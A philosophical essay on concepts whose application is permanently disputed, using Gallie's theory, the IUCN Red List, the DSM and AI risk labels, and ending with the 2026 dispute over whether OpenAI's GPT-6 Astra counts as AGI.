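# Governing around concepts whose application is permanently disputed

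## Labels that must be applied before their meaning is agreed

Laws, contracts and professional codes often depend on words that competent people apply differently. A conservation law protects "threatened" species, an insurance policy covers treatment for a "mental disorder", and a technology company promises extra safeguards for any AI model with "dangerous capabilities". Biologists, psychiatrists and engineers disagree about where these words apply, in some cases for decades. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie proposed that disputes over certain concepts never end, and he called these essentially contested concepts. Institutions classify cases under disputed words anyway, and some have developed elaborate procedures for doing so.

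Institutions apply disputed labels because they can't wait for agreement. An insurer has to pay or refuse a claim for psychiatric treatment even while philosophers disagree about what a mental disorder is. Putting off the decision isn't neutral either. If officials won't call a fish threatened until biologists agree on what the word means, boats keep catching it as if it had been ruled safe. Likewise, a company that releases an AI model while still debating whether it is dangerous is in practice treating it as safe.

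Rule-makers can replace a disputed word with something measurable. For example, a law could cover every species with fewer than a set number of adults, without mentioning threat. This makes the rule easier to apply, but somebody has to choose the number, and the main reason for preferring one number to another is a view about which species are in trouble. The argument doesn't end but moves from the officials who apply the rule to the people who write it. That is often an improvement, since the writers can have the argument once and in public instead of again for each species.

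### Concept, criteria, label and trigger

People who argue about a classification often use one word for several different things, which are easy to tell apart in the case of legal adulthood. The *concept* is maturity, the ability to run one's own affairs. Maturity is hard to observe, so in most countries the law relies on a *criterion*, a written test that a case must meet, and the test is age. Eighteen is the *threshold*, the value at which the criterion counts as met. A person who meets it receives the *label* "adult". The label sets off legal consequences, such as the power to sign a binding contract, and each consequence is a *trigger*.

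Many people who think turning 18 is a crude stand-in for maturity still want courts to apply the age limit strictly, because otherwise judges would have to assess the maturity of every teenager who buys a car. Legislators can also change one legal consequence of adulthood while leaving the others alone. In 2007 Austria's parliament lowered the voting age to 16 and kept legal adulthood at 18, without having to settle what maturity is.

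The same separation helps with harder cases, because objections that sound alike call for different remedies. Someone who calls a label "wrong" may mean that its criteria are a poor guide to the concept, in which case the remedy is to rewrite them. They may mean that an official misread the evidence in one case, and then an appeal is enough. Often they accept the label and object only to its consequences. A patient might agree with a diagnosis but think it outrageous that an employer can ask about it. Rewriting the diagnostic criteria would not help that patient, and might harm others who need the diagnosis to get treatment.

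### The Red List, the DSM and AI risk categories

The Red List of Threatened Species classifies species by their risk of extinction. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, began listing species in the early 1960s and used no numerical criteria for about thirty years. In 1987 its Species Survival Commission appointed the biologist Georgina Mace to lead the design of a more consistent system, which the IUCN Council adopted in 1994. Assessors now use quantitative thresholds to place each species in a category, from Least Concern up to Extinct, and "threatened" means Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered. *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, by Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, gives the 2025 totals as 172,620 species assessed and 48,646 threatened. After IUCN's update of 3 December 2026,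 the totals were 180,090 and 50,633, according to Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026). About 28 percent of assessed species were threatened in both years, but this share is not an estimate for all life, because IUCN has assessed only a tiny fraction of fungi and of arthropods, which include insects. IUCN assigns the categories but mostly leaves others to decide what follows from them. Governments consult the list when deciding which species to protect by law, donors use it to direct grants, and companies use it to check their effects on wildlife. Akçakaya and colleagues point out that these uses go well beyond the list's original purpose.

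The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's catalogue of recognised mental disorders, with symptoms and other criteria for each. The current edition, DSM-5-TR, dates from 2022. The association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) reports that one of its committees published five papers in January 2026 proposing a route to the next edition. The association's *What is the DSM* describes the manual as the "authoritative guide" to diagnosis in the United States and much of the world. This is the publisher's own description, but the manual's use in clinics, schools, hospitals, courtrooms and the insurance business supports it fairly well. Researchers also use the manual, so that a study of depression in one city concerns roughly the same condition as a study in another. Meeting the criteria does not automatically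 produce a diagnosis. The association's *Use of the Manual* (2022) warns clinicians against simply checking off symptoms and asks for a careful history and an account of the social, psychological and biological factors behind the patient's condition. Psychiatric News' *Facts About DSM-5-TR* addresses whether the new edition might affect a patient's diagnosis or insurance coverage, and says the text revisions should affect neither for existing diagnoses.

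AI risk categories are the labels that laws and company frameworks use to pick out the models that need extra safeguards. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Several large developers publish frameworks based on the idea of a *dangerous capability*, an ability that could enable severe harm, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon. A *capability threshold* is the level of such an ability at which the company promises stronger protection, such as tighter security around the model or limits on who may use it. The first company framework appeared in 2023, almost thirty years after the Red List's numerical criteria. Unlike the Red List, a company framework usually fixes the criteria, the label and the trigger in a single document, and the company that applies the label also bears the burden of the trigger.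 Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a broader and vaguer label for AI with wide abilities comparable to a human's. Writers define it in very different ways, but it has had contractual force in the agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft.

### Missing facts, vague boundaries and conflict over what matters

People can disagree about a label for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy. Suppose a block of flats has a rule against unreasonable noise at night.

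A tenant complains that drumming from the flat above woke her at three in the morning. The man upstairs replies that he was away that weekend. They agree that the noise rule forbids drumming at that hour and disagree only about what happened, which a recording or a train ticket would settle.

Much of the argument over particular Red List entries is of this kind. In December 2026 IUCN moved the sei whale, a large baleen whale, from Endangered to Vulnerable. Nitnaware (2026), in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, reports that the change was based on an estimated increase from about 15,000 mature animals in the mid-1970s to about 45,000 today. But sei whales are hard to study because they keep to deep offshore waters. The population is still estimated to be 50 to 70 percent below its 1956 level, which is a wide range for a species whose label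 depends on the size of its decline.

Sometimes the missing facts lie in the future. In April 2026, IUCN listed two Antarctic animals as Endangered on very different evidence, described in its *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026). The fur seal population has already fallen, from an estimated 2,187,000 mature animals in 1999 to 944,000 in 2025. Most of the emperor penguin's projected decline has not happened yet. Satellite images indicate a loss of around 10 percent between 2009 and 2018, and the label rests on models in which shrinking sea ice halves the population by the 2080s. A biologist who rejects the penguin's label presumably distrusts the models, and in sixty years it will be clear who was right. When the evidence is too thin to support any inference about a species' relative risk, IUCN labels it Data Deficient. This spares assessors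 from guessing, but a government must still decide whether to license a mine in the species' habitat.

Nobody can go back and count sei whales in 1956, so an argument about that number could last as long as people care about it. It would still not be permanent in Gallie's sense, because both sides can say what evidence would end it.

Back in the flats, the next complaint is about drumming at 9.40 in the evening. This time everyone agrees on what happened and when, but they disagree about whether 9.40 is "night". Three in the morning clearly is and noon isn't, but the word has no sharp boundary in between, and more recording wouldn't reveal one. The residents hold a meeting and settle the matter by agreeing that night starts at ten o'clock. A few would have preferred nine or eleven, but nobody thinks ten o'clock is wrong about what night really is.

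Thresholds in official criteria serve the same purpose. The Red List divides a continuous range of extinction risk into categories, so a whale population can move from Endangered to Vulnerable without any abrupt change in its condition. A sharp line can also give two nearly identical cases different labels. People who write criteria know this and generally accept it, just as people accept that in most countries someone can't vote the day before they turn 18.

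The last quarrel in the building is harder. A music student practises the piano from seven to nine every evening, well before the ten o'clock line. The nurse next door works nights and sleeps at exactly those hours. They have measured the volume and agree on the reading, so more measurement won't help. They disagree about whether the practising is *unreasonable*, the word the rule started from. The student gives most weight to keeping to ordinary hours for a legitimate purpose, and the nurse to the harm to the person on the other side of the wall. Each sees the force of the other's point but gives it less weight. The residents could again agree on a rule, say one hour of practice a day, and both neighbours might obey it for years, but it would settle only what the student may do. The nurse could still think the practising unreasonable and have decent arguments for saying so.

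Many disagreements in psychiatry are over whether a diagnosis should apply to facts that both sides accept. DSM-5-TR, for example, added a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder. Two psychiatrists may agree on every detail about a widow who, two years after her husband's death, still cannot work or bear to see friends. One gives most weight to her suffering and to the life she has stopped leading, and wants to diagnose her so that she can get treatment. The other thinks that intense grief is part of losing a husband, and that telling a mourner she is ill is itself harmful. Interviewing the widow for longer would not settle their disagreement, nor would moving the manual's cut-off for adults from one year after the death to three.

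Evaluators can disagree in a similar way about an AI model. Suppose testers agree on how much a model helps an untrained person trying to grow a pathogen, and agree that the same ability speeds up vaccine research. One evaluator looks at the worst use and calls the capability dangerous. Another weighs the benefit against how much the model adds to what a determined person could already find in a library, and does not call it dangerous. Better tests would reduce the disagreement, since part of it is about how many people would misuse the model, but they might not end it.

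Most real disputes mix these elements, and one can turn into another. Akçakaya and colleagues explain that when the data on a species leave several Red List categories plausible, assessors choose one according to their tolerance for risk and report the full range alongside it. The uncertainty comes from missing facts, but the choice among the remaining categories depends on whether the assessors think it worse to raise a false alarm or to miss a species in decline. People who mistake such a conflict for a shortage of evidence will keep commissioning studies that cannot settle it. It is probably as harmful to give up on a question as a matter of values when a good survey would have answered it.

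Of the three sources of dispute, only conflict over what matters can persist once people have complete information and have agreed where to draw the line, so only it could make a dispute permanent. Even these conflicts can end. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association's trustees voted to remove homosexuality from the DSM's list of disorders after a bitter argument, partly about evidence and partly about whether departing from a social norm can make a person ill. Psychiatrists on both sides had reasons they thought respectable, but half a century later hardly anyone in the profession would reopen the question.

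## What makes a dispute over a concept permanent

Psychiatrists' bitter dispute over whether homosexuality is a mental disorder ended. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that disputes over some other concepts never end, and that this does not discredit the people who continue them. His main examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life.

Gallie began with the example of a painting. Two people may disagree about whether the artist used oils or tempera, but they mean the same thing by "oils", and a close look at the paint should settle the question. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they may find that they use the phrase in different ways. Gallie was struck that each side goes on claiming that its own use is the proper one and arguing for it, instead of recognising that "work of art" serves different functions for different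 schools of critics and agreeing to differ.

Observers tend to explain persistent disputes over a concept in one of two ways. In practical life they suspect that the arguments hide interests or tastes, and in philosophy they suspect a deep-seated intellectual quirk. Gallie accepted that both happen, but he claimed that some other disputes cannot be resolved by argument and are nevertheless "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence". Most of his critics have found it hard to believe both parts of that claim at once.

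### A championship without a scoreboard

Gallie imagined a championship with no official judges, no count of points and no end to the season. The game resembles skittles, and players only bowl at some objects. A bowler can concentrate on speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. Everyone needs a little of each, but each team builds its style around one of them. The title goes to the side that plays the game best, though a team presumably needs some successes to be in the running. In an ordinary league, the winners stay champions for a year however badly they play afterwards, but in Gallie's championship they may lose their standing the next day.

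The crowd does the judging. Each team has a core of loyal supporters, and it wins over floating supporters because its play impresses them and, Gallie adds, because the loyal ones cheer loudly and talk persuasively. At any moment one team has the biggest and noisiest following, and everyone may admit that it is the champion in effect. The other teams' supporters still call their own side the true champions, the destined champions, or the champions morally speaking. Gallie insists that, besides trying to be in the majority, they believe their team is playing best and want other people to accept both their team and their idea of good bowling.

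A neutral visitor could not settle which team bowls better by watching more carefully. Suppose the fast bowlers have done remarkably well on an alley that doesn't suit speed, while the accurate bowlers have coped with quite different difficulties. To say who has done better, the visitor would have to know how to weigh speed against accuracy, which is what the teams disagree about.

### Gallie's conditions, tried on democracy

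Gallie listed seven conditions that a concept must meet for disputes over it to be permanent and worth continuing. He applied them to democracy as a popular ideal, the demand for more equality that runs through countless revolts, constitutions and party programmes. He set aside the term's technical uses in political science.

First, the word must be *appraisive*, meaning that using it credits somebody with an achievement. "Democratic" does this. Gallie thought that over the previous 150 years it had become the highest political compliment, and that, apart from efficiency and security, the main question about any major policy was whether it was democratic. Because the word is a compliment, people have a reason to fight for it instead of giving it up and coining another.

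The achievement must also be *internally complex*, with several parts, although people value it as a whole. Gallie names three parts of democracy. A majority of citizens can choose and remove governments. All citizens, whatever their race, creed or sex, can reach political office on equal terms. Citizens take a continuous, active part in political life at every level.

Because the achievement has such parts, it is *variously describable*. One person may rank the power to vote a government out first and another may rank participation first, and both descriptions make sense. Gallie rejected as confused an objection he expected from western readers, that elections can't be ranked among other features because there is no democracy without them. He argued that if office were open to everyone and citizens took part in politics all the time, the government might respond closely to popular opinion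 without a secret ballot or competing parties. He compared this with the practice of certain churches that claim to satisfy democratic demands.

This is probably the weakest step in Gallie's treatment of democracy. He was writing during the Cold War, when governments that allowed no free elections insisted on calling themselves democratic. A reader who has seen how those governments treated dissent may well conclude that democracy requires the power to remove rulers. People could still rank the other parts of the concept differently, so it would still meet the condition, but they would have less to argue about than Gallie supposed.

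The concept must also be *open*, meaning that what counts as the achievement changes with circumstances in ways nobody can specify in advance. For example, people raise and lower their democratic targets as conditions change. In the nineteenth century, many observers called a country democratic even if no woman there could vote, and hardly anyone would do so now.

In a footnote, Gallie tries to show that a lasting dispute needs all four of these features. It is not enough that a thing has several parts and can be described in several ways. A library can shelve its books by subject, author or date, and without some special reason it would be silly to insist that one arrangement is the true one. If the description also carries praise, people have a reason to press for their own arrangement, because it affects what others admire. Even then, experience might gradually teach everyone to prefer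 the same one. Openness prevents this, because new circumstances may reveal merits in a side that seemed beaten.

Next, the parties must use the word *against rival uses*. Each knows that others dispute its use and has at least some appreciation of their criteria. A campaigner who says that referendums are more democratic than parliaments knows roughly what a defender of parliaments will reply, and speaks with that reply in mind. Gallie calls this using a concept "both aggressively and defensively". This condition completes his definition, and the remaining two have a different purpose.

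### Playing the same game

Gallie himself raised the most damaging objection, which is that the teams may only think they are playing the same game. If one is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, each may be very good at what it does, and they have nothing to argue about. Many quarrels are like this. Two friends might disagree about whether the bank is a pleasant place for lunch because one means the riverside and the other means the building with the cash machines. Their dispute ends as soon as a third person points this out. The conditions so far do not distinguish a long and angry version of that mistake from a real contest.

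Gallie argues that the rival uses must descend from a shared *exemplar*. In his championship example, the exemplar is an original team, or a tradition of teams, whose play everyone recognises as the way to play the game. That play was complex, so its admirers came to prize different things in it. The fast bowlers and the accurate bowlers both claim to be carrying it on, which gives them something to disagree about. For democracy, the exemplar is a long tradition of demands, revolts and reforms against inequality. Gallie admits that this is vague but thinks the vagueness is harmless, noting that many different movements say the French Revolution inspired them.

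The condition therefore tests whether the people in a dispute can find a case that they all accept as an instance of the concept, and whether each can explain how their own use of the concept continues from that case. Two people arguing about referendums probably can, but the friends at lunch can't, because they share no example of a bank with the features that either of them is talking about.

Ernest Gellner, a philosopher and anthropologist, objected that Gallie had undermined his own idea. If everybody accepts the authority of the exemplar, there seems to be an uncontested concept behind the contested one, and the disputants could settle the matter by consulting it. The objection works against an exemplar that comes with its own explanation of what is good about it. It has less force against a set of cases that people all admire but disagree about why. But then the parties may not all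 share the same cases. For example, one person's idea of democracy may come from the Westminster parliament and another's from the Paris Commune of 1871.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, suggested a looser tie between the parties to a dispute. Van der Burg (2017), in *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept*, reports his view that they need only offer different answers to a common problem. Van der Burg adds that the tie could also be an agreed formula, such as "government of the people, by the people, for the people", or an agreed minimum, such as an equal vote for every citizen. These changes drop Gallie's claim about historical descent but keep the test that two people have a real dispute about a concept if they accept something about it in common before they start to disagree.

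Gallie's last condition is that competition improves the achievement, or at least that this is plausible. In his example of rival teams, the fast team would not have become so fast without trying to lure supporters away from the accurate team, whose accuracy improved for the same reason. The condition is meant to justify keeping the disputed word rather than dropping it, but Gallie hedged it heavily. He allowed that competition might wreck the activity, that players and supporters might neglect their work and ruin themselves, or that the rivalry might split them into savage political camps. Democracy was his leading example, and he declined to predict whether rivalry over the word was more likely to "fan the flames of conflict" between nations. Democracy therefore meets the condition only if that rivalry turns out well.

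Waldron is more hopeful about such disputes. *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* (2002) examines the dispute over counting Florida's votes in the 2000 presidential election, when almost everyone involved appealed in public to the rule of law. Some took it to require that the courts resolve the matter, and others that the litigation stop. Waldron thinks some listeners who began with one of these ideas came away with a better one that took account of both. *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept* (Waldron, 2021) maintains that the long history of dispute over the rule of law enriches the purposes for which people invoke it. But opinions on the Florida case reliably followed party loyalty, so the claim that the dispute improved people's ideas needs more evidence.

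### Contested and contestable

Some concepts could be disputed endlessly but currently aren't. A community may agree on what democracy means, a court may have fixed a term's meaning, or a government may have forbidden the discussion. Gallie noticed the difference between what could be disputed and what is, but did little with it. Van der Burg defines a concept as *contestable* if it is appraisive, complex, variously describable and open, and as *contested* if people are also arguing about it.

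Van der Burg also drops Gallie's requirement that the parties recognise each other's criteria. People in a political fight are seldom that detached. Under the requirement, a concept would become essentially contested as soon as two people realised they had been talking past each other, even though the concept had not changed.

Contestability also comes in degrees. The secrecy of elections is part of the ideal of democracy, but most legal systems have spelled it out in such detail that hardly anyone disputes it. The political scientist Arnold Heidenheimer has argued that democracy itself is a formerly contested concept, because the collapse of communism removed the main rival use. Van der Burg doubts this and points out that Danes and Americans still hold very different views of what democracy involves. At any given moment, it can be hard to tell whether people have stopped arguing over a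 word for good or only until circumstances change. Later philosophers have called such quiet periods "practical closure" and "decontestation", and rule-makers can create them on purpose.

### Whether one use can be better than another

If no general principle can show which use of a concept is best, all uses may seem equally good. John Gray, a political philosopher, thought that any strong version of Gallie's thesis would drive its supporters into a sceptical nihilism. He also asked how people could be having a contest if nobody could, in principle, win. Clarke (1979), in *Eccentrically Contested Concepts*, approached the issue through a dispute about power. Steven Lukes had called power an essentially contested concept, and K. I. Macdonald had replied that the dispute lay between people with rival values, not within the concept. Clarke rejected Gallie's notion altogether, arguing that one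 could at most call some concepts contestable, and that anyone who did so would have to accept one person's private and eccentric usage as equally valid to anybody else's.

Gallie had tried to answer this worry in advance. He describes a wavering supporter of a team whose style lies midway between two others. When one of those two, the fast team, gives a performance that shows him more clearly what it has been getting out of the game's original tradition, he changes sides. Firmer supporters of his old team stay, but the performance shakes them a little, and they now expect their own side to come up with an answer. Supporters of the third team at least take notice. The performance therefore counts for something even with people it doesn't convert, and the waverer's move was reasonable given what he already believed and why.

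This shows that people can have good reasons for changing their use of a word. It doesn't show that the new use is better than the old one, so a relativist could accept it. Christine Swanton replied in a 1985 article that some uses can be better than others even if people never agree on which is best. Väyrynen gives an example in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*. Two people discussing international development might agree to call countries "democratic" where citizens have very little access to office and very little influence on policy. An outsider could still criticise their standard on the basis of many kinds of facts. Calling a hereditary dictatorship democratic because the dictator is popular is open to the same criticism, since that use does badly on each of Gallie's three parts of democracy, however one ranks them.

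I think this answers Clarke. It doesn't settle the middle cases, where one use does better on participation and another on elections, and van der Burg's description of Gallie as a pluralist fits those. Opposing lawyers in a constitutional case may each sincerely believe that their reading of a clause is the best one while admitting that they have no argument that would compel everyone to accept it. Despite his warnings, Gray (1978) concluded in *On Liberty, Liberalism and Essential Contestability* that the dispute over what freedom means was not an insurmountable obstacle to a working definition of liberalism. He added that arguments in social philosophy persuade rather than prove.

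### Words of blame and words of neither kind

Gallie wrote only about words of praise. People fight just as hard over words of condemnation, and van der Burg notes that other writers have counted "injustice", "terrorism" and "rape" as contested concepts. Most of Gallie's conditions extend easily to such words. A word can carry blame, have several parts that people rank differently, and change with circumstances, and the shared exemplar becomes a case that everyone agrees is dreadful. The last condition, that competition develops the exemplar to its highest form, needs rewriting because nobody wants that for terrorism. Competition could instead improve people's grasp of what is wrong with it. The extension matters for official categories because many of them, such as "threatened" and "disorder", are warnings.

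Väyrynen goes further and doubts that a word has to be evaluative for its application to be permanently disputed. The example is "painful". Suppose a patient has a long spell of mild pain one day and a few short bursts of severe pain the next. Which day was more painful depends on the relative weight one gives to intensity and duration. People can reasonably weigh these differently, and nobody can list in advance every consideration that might matter. So the word is complex, variously describable and open. But to call an experience painful is not to say that it is bad. Someone who denied that pain is bad would be making a mistake, perhaps a terrible one, without misunderstanding the word.

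"Species" is another of Väyrynen's examples. Biologists count wolves and coyotes as separate species even though they can interbreed, and they also sort asexually reproducing organisms into species, although the interbreeding test can't apply to them. They use several criteria and sometimes weigh them differently. Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept would meet his other conditions, but on this evidence he was wrong.

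If Väyrynen is right, a word is open to this kind of dispute because it sums up several dimensions in one verdict. Praise and blame, like money or comfort, affect how much people care about the answer. Two colleagues who share an office may argue for a long time about whether it is cold if one fears falling ill and the other fears sweating before a date. People may quickly settle or drop a question of justice when little depends on it. So Väyrynen would not expect a dispute to last just because it is over a moral word.

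### Overuse, and a looser reading

The phrase "essentially contested" has spread widely since 1956, perhaps too widely. Waldron complains that it is open to overuse, and that American law reviews often use it to mean only that a dispute is heated and has no end in sight. He found more than forty concepts that legal writers had described this way. In the later essay he suggests that some people read "essentially" as a mere intensifier, so that the phrase means "very, very contested" and serves as a reason to avoid the word altogether. Garver (1990), in an article also called *Essentially Contested Concepts*, remarks that people use the phrase in "acts of incantation and as a substitute for argument".

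The substitution does some harm. A politician may call fairness an essentially contested concept to avoid defending his tax plan. Political theorists have also objected that the phrase draws attention away from other causes of conflict. Van der Burg concedes much of this, because many political disputes are about money, power and the protection of particular interests, and analyzing the word "justice" will explain only part of them.

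David Collier, Fernando Daniel Hidalgo and Andrea Olivia Maciuceanu have proposed a looser way to use Gallie's account. Gallie called it an explanatory hypothesis, which suggests that it is either right or wrong and that a concept must meet all seven of its conditions. The three political scientists prefer to treat the conditions as a framework of questions to ask about a troublesome concept, and to judge it by whether the answers are useful. Parties to a dispute sometimes ignore each other's criteria, which breaks one condition, but the others may still help to explain why they disagree.

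Gallie's text gives some support to treating his conditions as a framework rather than a hypothesis, for he says that none of his own examples fits them perfectly. A framework that need not hold in every case can help someone find the sources of a disagreement. But it is hard to refute, and for the same reason it can't show that a particular dispute will never end.

### What is left if the strong thesis fails

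The strong thesis probably fails, at least as a claim that a special class of concepts has a structure that guarantees endless dispute. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a dissertation on Gallie and his critics, Pennanen (2021) judges that attempts to make a firm enough case for the existence of such concepts have arguably failed. Pennanen instead attributes the disputes to how people use concepts when they are trying to persuade one another and can reasonably disagree. Historical evidence can show only that a dispute hasn't ended yet, not that it never will.

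A more modest claim survives the criticism. Sincere, well-informed people who accept the same examples can rank the parts of a complex thing differently. They may have no agreed method for correcting one another, though their arguments can still be good or bad. The nurse and the piano student in the block of flats were in this position over the word "unreasonable". Their disagreement only has to last longer than the residents can wait for a rule, so nobody needs to prove that it will last for ever. People still need to keep looking at the evidence, since a long dispute may turn out to rest on missing facts, a vague boundary or two meanings of one word.

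Gallie did not write about official classification, but his championship can help us interpret it. The bodies that classify species and illnesses have supplied most of what he left out of his game. The Red List uses numerical thresholds as a score. Its assessments and the editions of the DSM are dated, so a label holds until somebody revises it, just as the winners of an ordinary league remain champions for the year even if their form collapses. Assessors, clinicians and committee members have the job of deciding. But whoever designs the scoring still has to choose how to weigh speed against accuracy, and a supporter of the accurate team can accept the published result while giving reasons why the league is counting the wrong things.

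## Whether general intelligence is a permanently disputed concept

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days well-informed people disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote, without Brockman's hedge, that AGI had arrived. Hours later the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

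The dispute over general intelligence could be like Gallie's championship, in which several teams claim one title and there is no official scorer. It could also be a misunderstanding about a word, like the two friends' disagreement about lunch at the bank. The philosopher David Chalmers has a procedure for telling these two kinds of dispute apart.

### Barring the word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, takes an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if going round means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means facing its front, then its side, then its back. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel are, so once people tell the two meanings apart they have nothing left to argue about.

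People often can't define their words well enough to find the difference this way. Chalmers's *method of elimination* works without definitions. The parties give up the disputed word and its obvious synonyms, then look for a sentence in their remaining words that they still disagree about and that was part of the original argument. It was part of the argument if settling it, either way, would bring reasonable people to agree on the original question. If they find such a sentence, they disagreed about something besides the word, and they can continue with the clearer version. If they can't, they were probably arguing only about the word. Chalmers allows an exception for ideas so basic that no other words express them. People whose only moral word was "good" couldn't restate a moral disagreement without it, even though they still disagreed. General intelligence is unlikely to be such a case,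 since people who argue about it readily switch to talking about memory, jobs and learning.

Some of the argument over AGI disappears when the term is taken away. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, by Musser, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, as saying "We got AGI when we started to have language". He means that the first large language models were clumsy but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind, in their Levels of AGI scheme, class early language models as only "Emerging AGI" and think that most people's idea of AGI belongs to a higher level. Both sides agree that these models could attempt a broad range of tasks but were not very good at them.

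More of the argument about Astra would remain if nobody could say "AGI", "general intelligence" or "human-level", because some of the parties also disagree about facts. Anyone with access to Astra and an eight-year-old could test Walsh's prediction. Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. People who disagree can look for counterexamples.

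Others disagree about what to measure. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks that a truly intelligent system would need far less reading and computing power than today's models. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman treats the choice between storing memories inside the network and writing notes on a scratchpad as a detail, provided that the system can learn and adapt. Two engineers could agree on how Astra remembers and still disagree about whether note-taking is learning. Chalmers would have them stop using the word "learning" as well. They might then find that they disagree about a fact, such as whether a system that relies on notes loses track during a month-long job. They might also find that one of them cares how efficiently a system acquires a skill, while the other cares only whether it does.

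They may also disagree about *what is at stake*. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age to using economic value as the standard because it ranks productivity above care, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning. No test of Astra could settle that objection. People can also disagree about what to do next without using the word "AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that on the day Huang promised the GPUs, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

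Chalmers adds that a dispute about a word can matter a great deal when the word appears in a law or contract, or when it carries a strong judgement, as "torture" does. The term "AGI" once had contractual force between OpenAI and Microsoft, and it still interests investors. According to Fortune (2026), when Huang made his announcement, Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make it.

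The philosopher Daniel Cohnitz argues in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (2020) that a merely verbal dispute depends on a mismatch in how the parties use a word, which they have overlooked and can easily resolve once they see it. In September 2026 hardly anyone had overlooked the mismatch. Marcus complained about the missing definition within hours, and Brockman told Stratechery that people have their own definitions of AGI. They went on arguing anyway, so they were not simply misunderstanding one another, though some may have continued because the word was worth money or prestige.

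### Six answers to what counts as the achievement

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration, sorts published definitions of AGI into five families by what a system must achieve to qualify, and identifies one position that rejects defining AGI. The verdicts below apply to systems from 2025 or earlier.

| Family | What a system must achieve | Verdict on those systems |
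|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Match or beat people at many mental tasks | Yes, if the tasks are favourable |
| Economic substitution | Do most valuable work as well as people, and more cheaply | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Reach a given level of skill over a broad range | Emerging, the lowest level |
| Psychometric profile | Match a well-educated adult in every main area of mental ability | No, with serious gaps in long-term memory |
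| Learning efficiency | Pick up unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do | No, with 24 percent on a key test |
| Refusal of the term | Nothing | None |

Task performance is a common-sense test of general intelligence. If a system does expert work across many professions, demanding more can seem pedantic. But the person claiming success usually picks the tasks, and "better than a human" means little without specifying which human.

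The economic family includes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such definitions measure something people have good reason to care about. But an employer may replace a worker with a machine that is merely cheaper, and nobody pays for some of the things people do with their minds. Small changes of wording also matter. Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which experts gave 2047 as the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but did not expect a 50% chance of full automation of labour until 2116.

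DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates a system's performance separately from the breadth of its abilities, and treats its autonomy as a further question. This makes a single yes-or-no answer about whether a system has general intelligence less important. The paper describes the kind of tests needed to assign a system a level but does not supply them.

Thirty-three authors proposed the psychometric definition, which takes its areas of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this model of human mental abilities for other purposes, so nobody can quietly drop an area in which machines do badly. However, a memory test written for people may not measure the same thing in a machine.

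The engineer François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His ARC-AGI puzzles are easy for people and hard to pass by memorising. Critics reply that the puzzles may mostly measure skill at that kind of puzzle.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman describing it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" moments before he welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Scholars make a more principled case against a single definition. They argue that any measure of intelligence involves a choice about which abilities to value, so people who want different futures ought to disagree about AGI.

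### Astra against the proposed tests

On 10 September, the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years.

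Astra did best on learning efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. Astra solved nearly everything when it could use OpenAI's own tools for managing its memory, though its score depended heavily on having them. It also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had expected people to keep their lead in this kind of efficiency.

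ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it points to its warning at the test's launch that a perfect score would not be proof. It adds that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and closed goals. The warning is a fair answer to anyone who suspects ARC Prize of changing its standard after seeing the result. But ARC Prize had said in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that AGI is here when a system can learn like a human, and had offered its data on 458 human players as the "receipt" for its claim that AGI was not here yet. On the measure ARC Prize chose, the gap between AI and human learning has closed, and ARC Prize has not said what result would be enough to show AGI.

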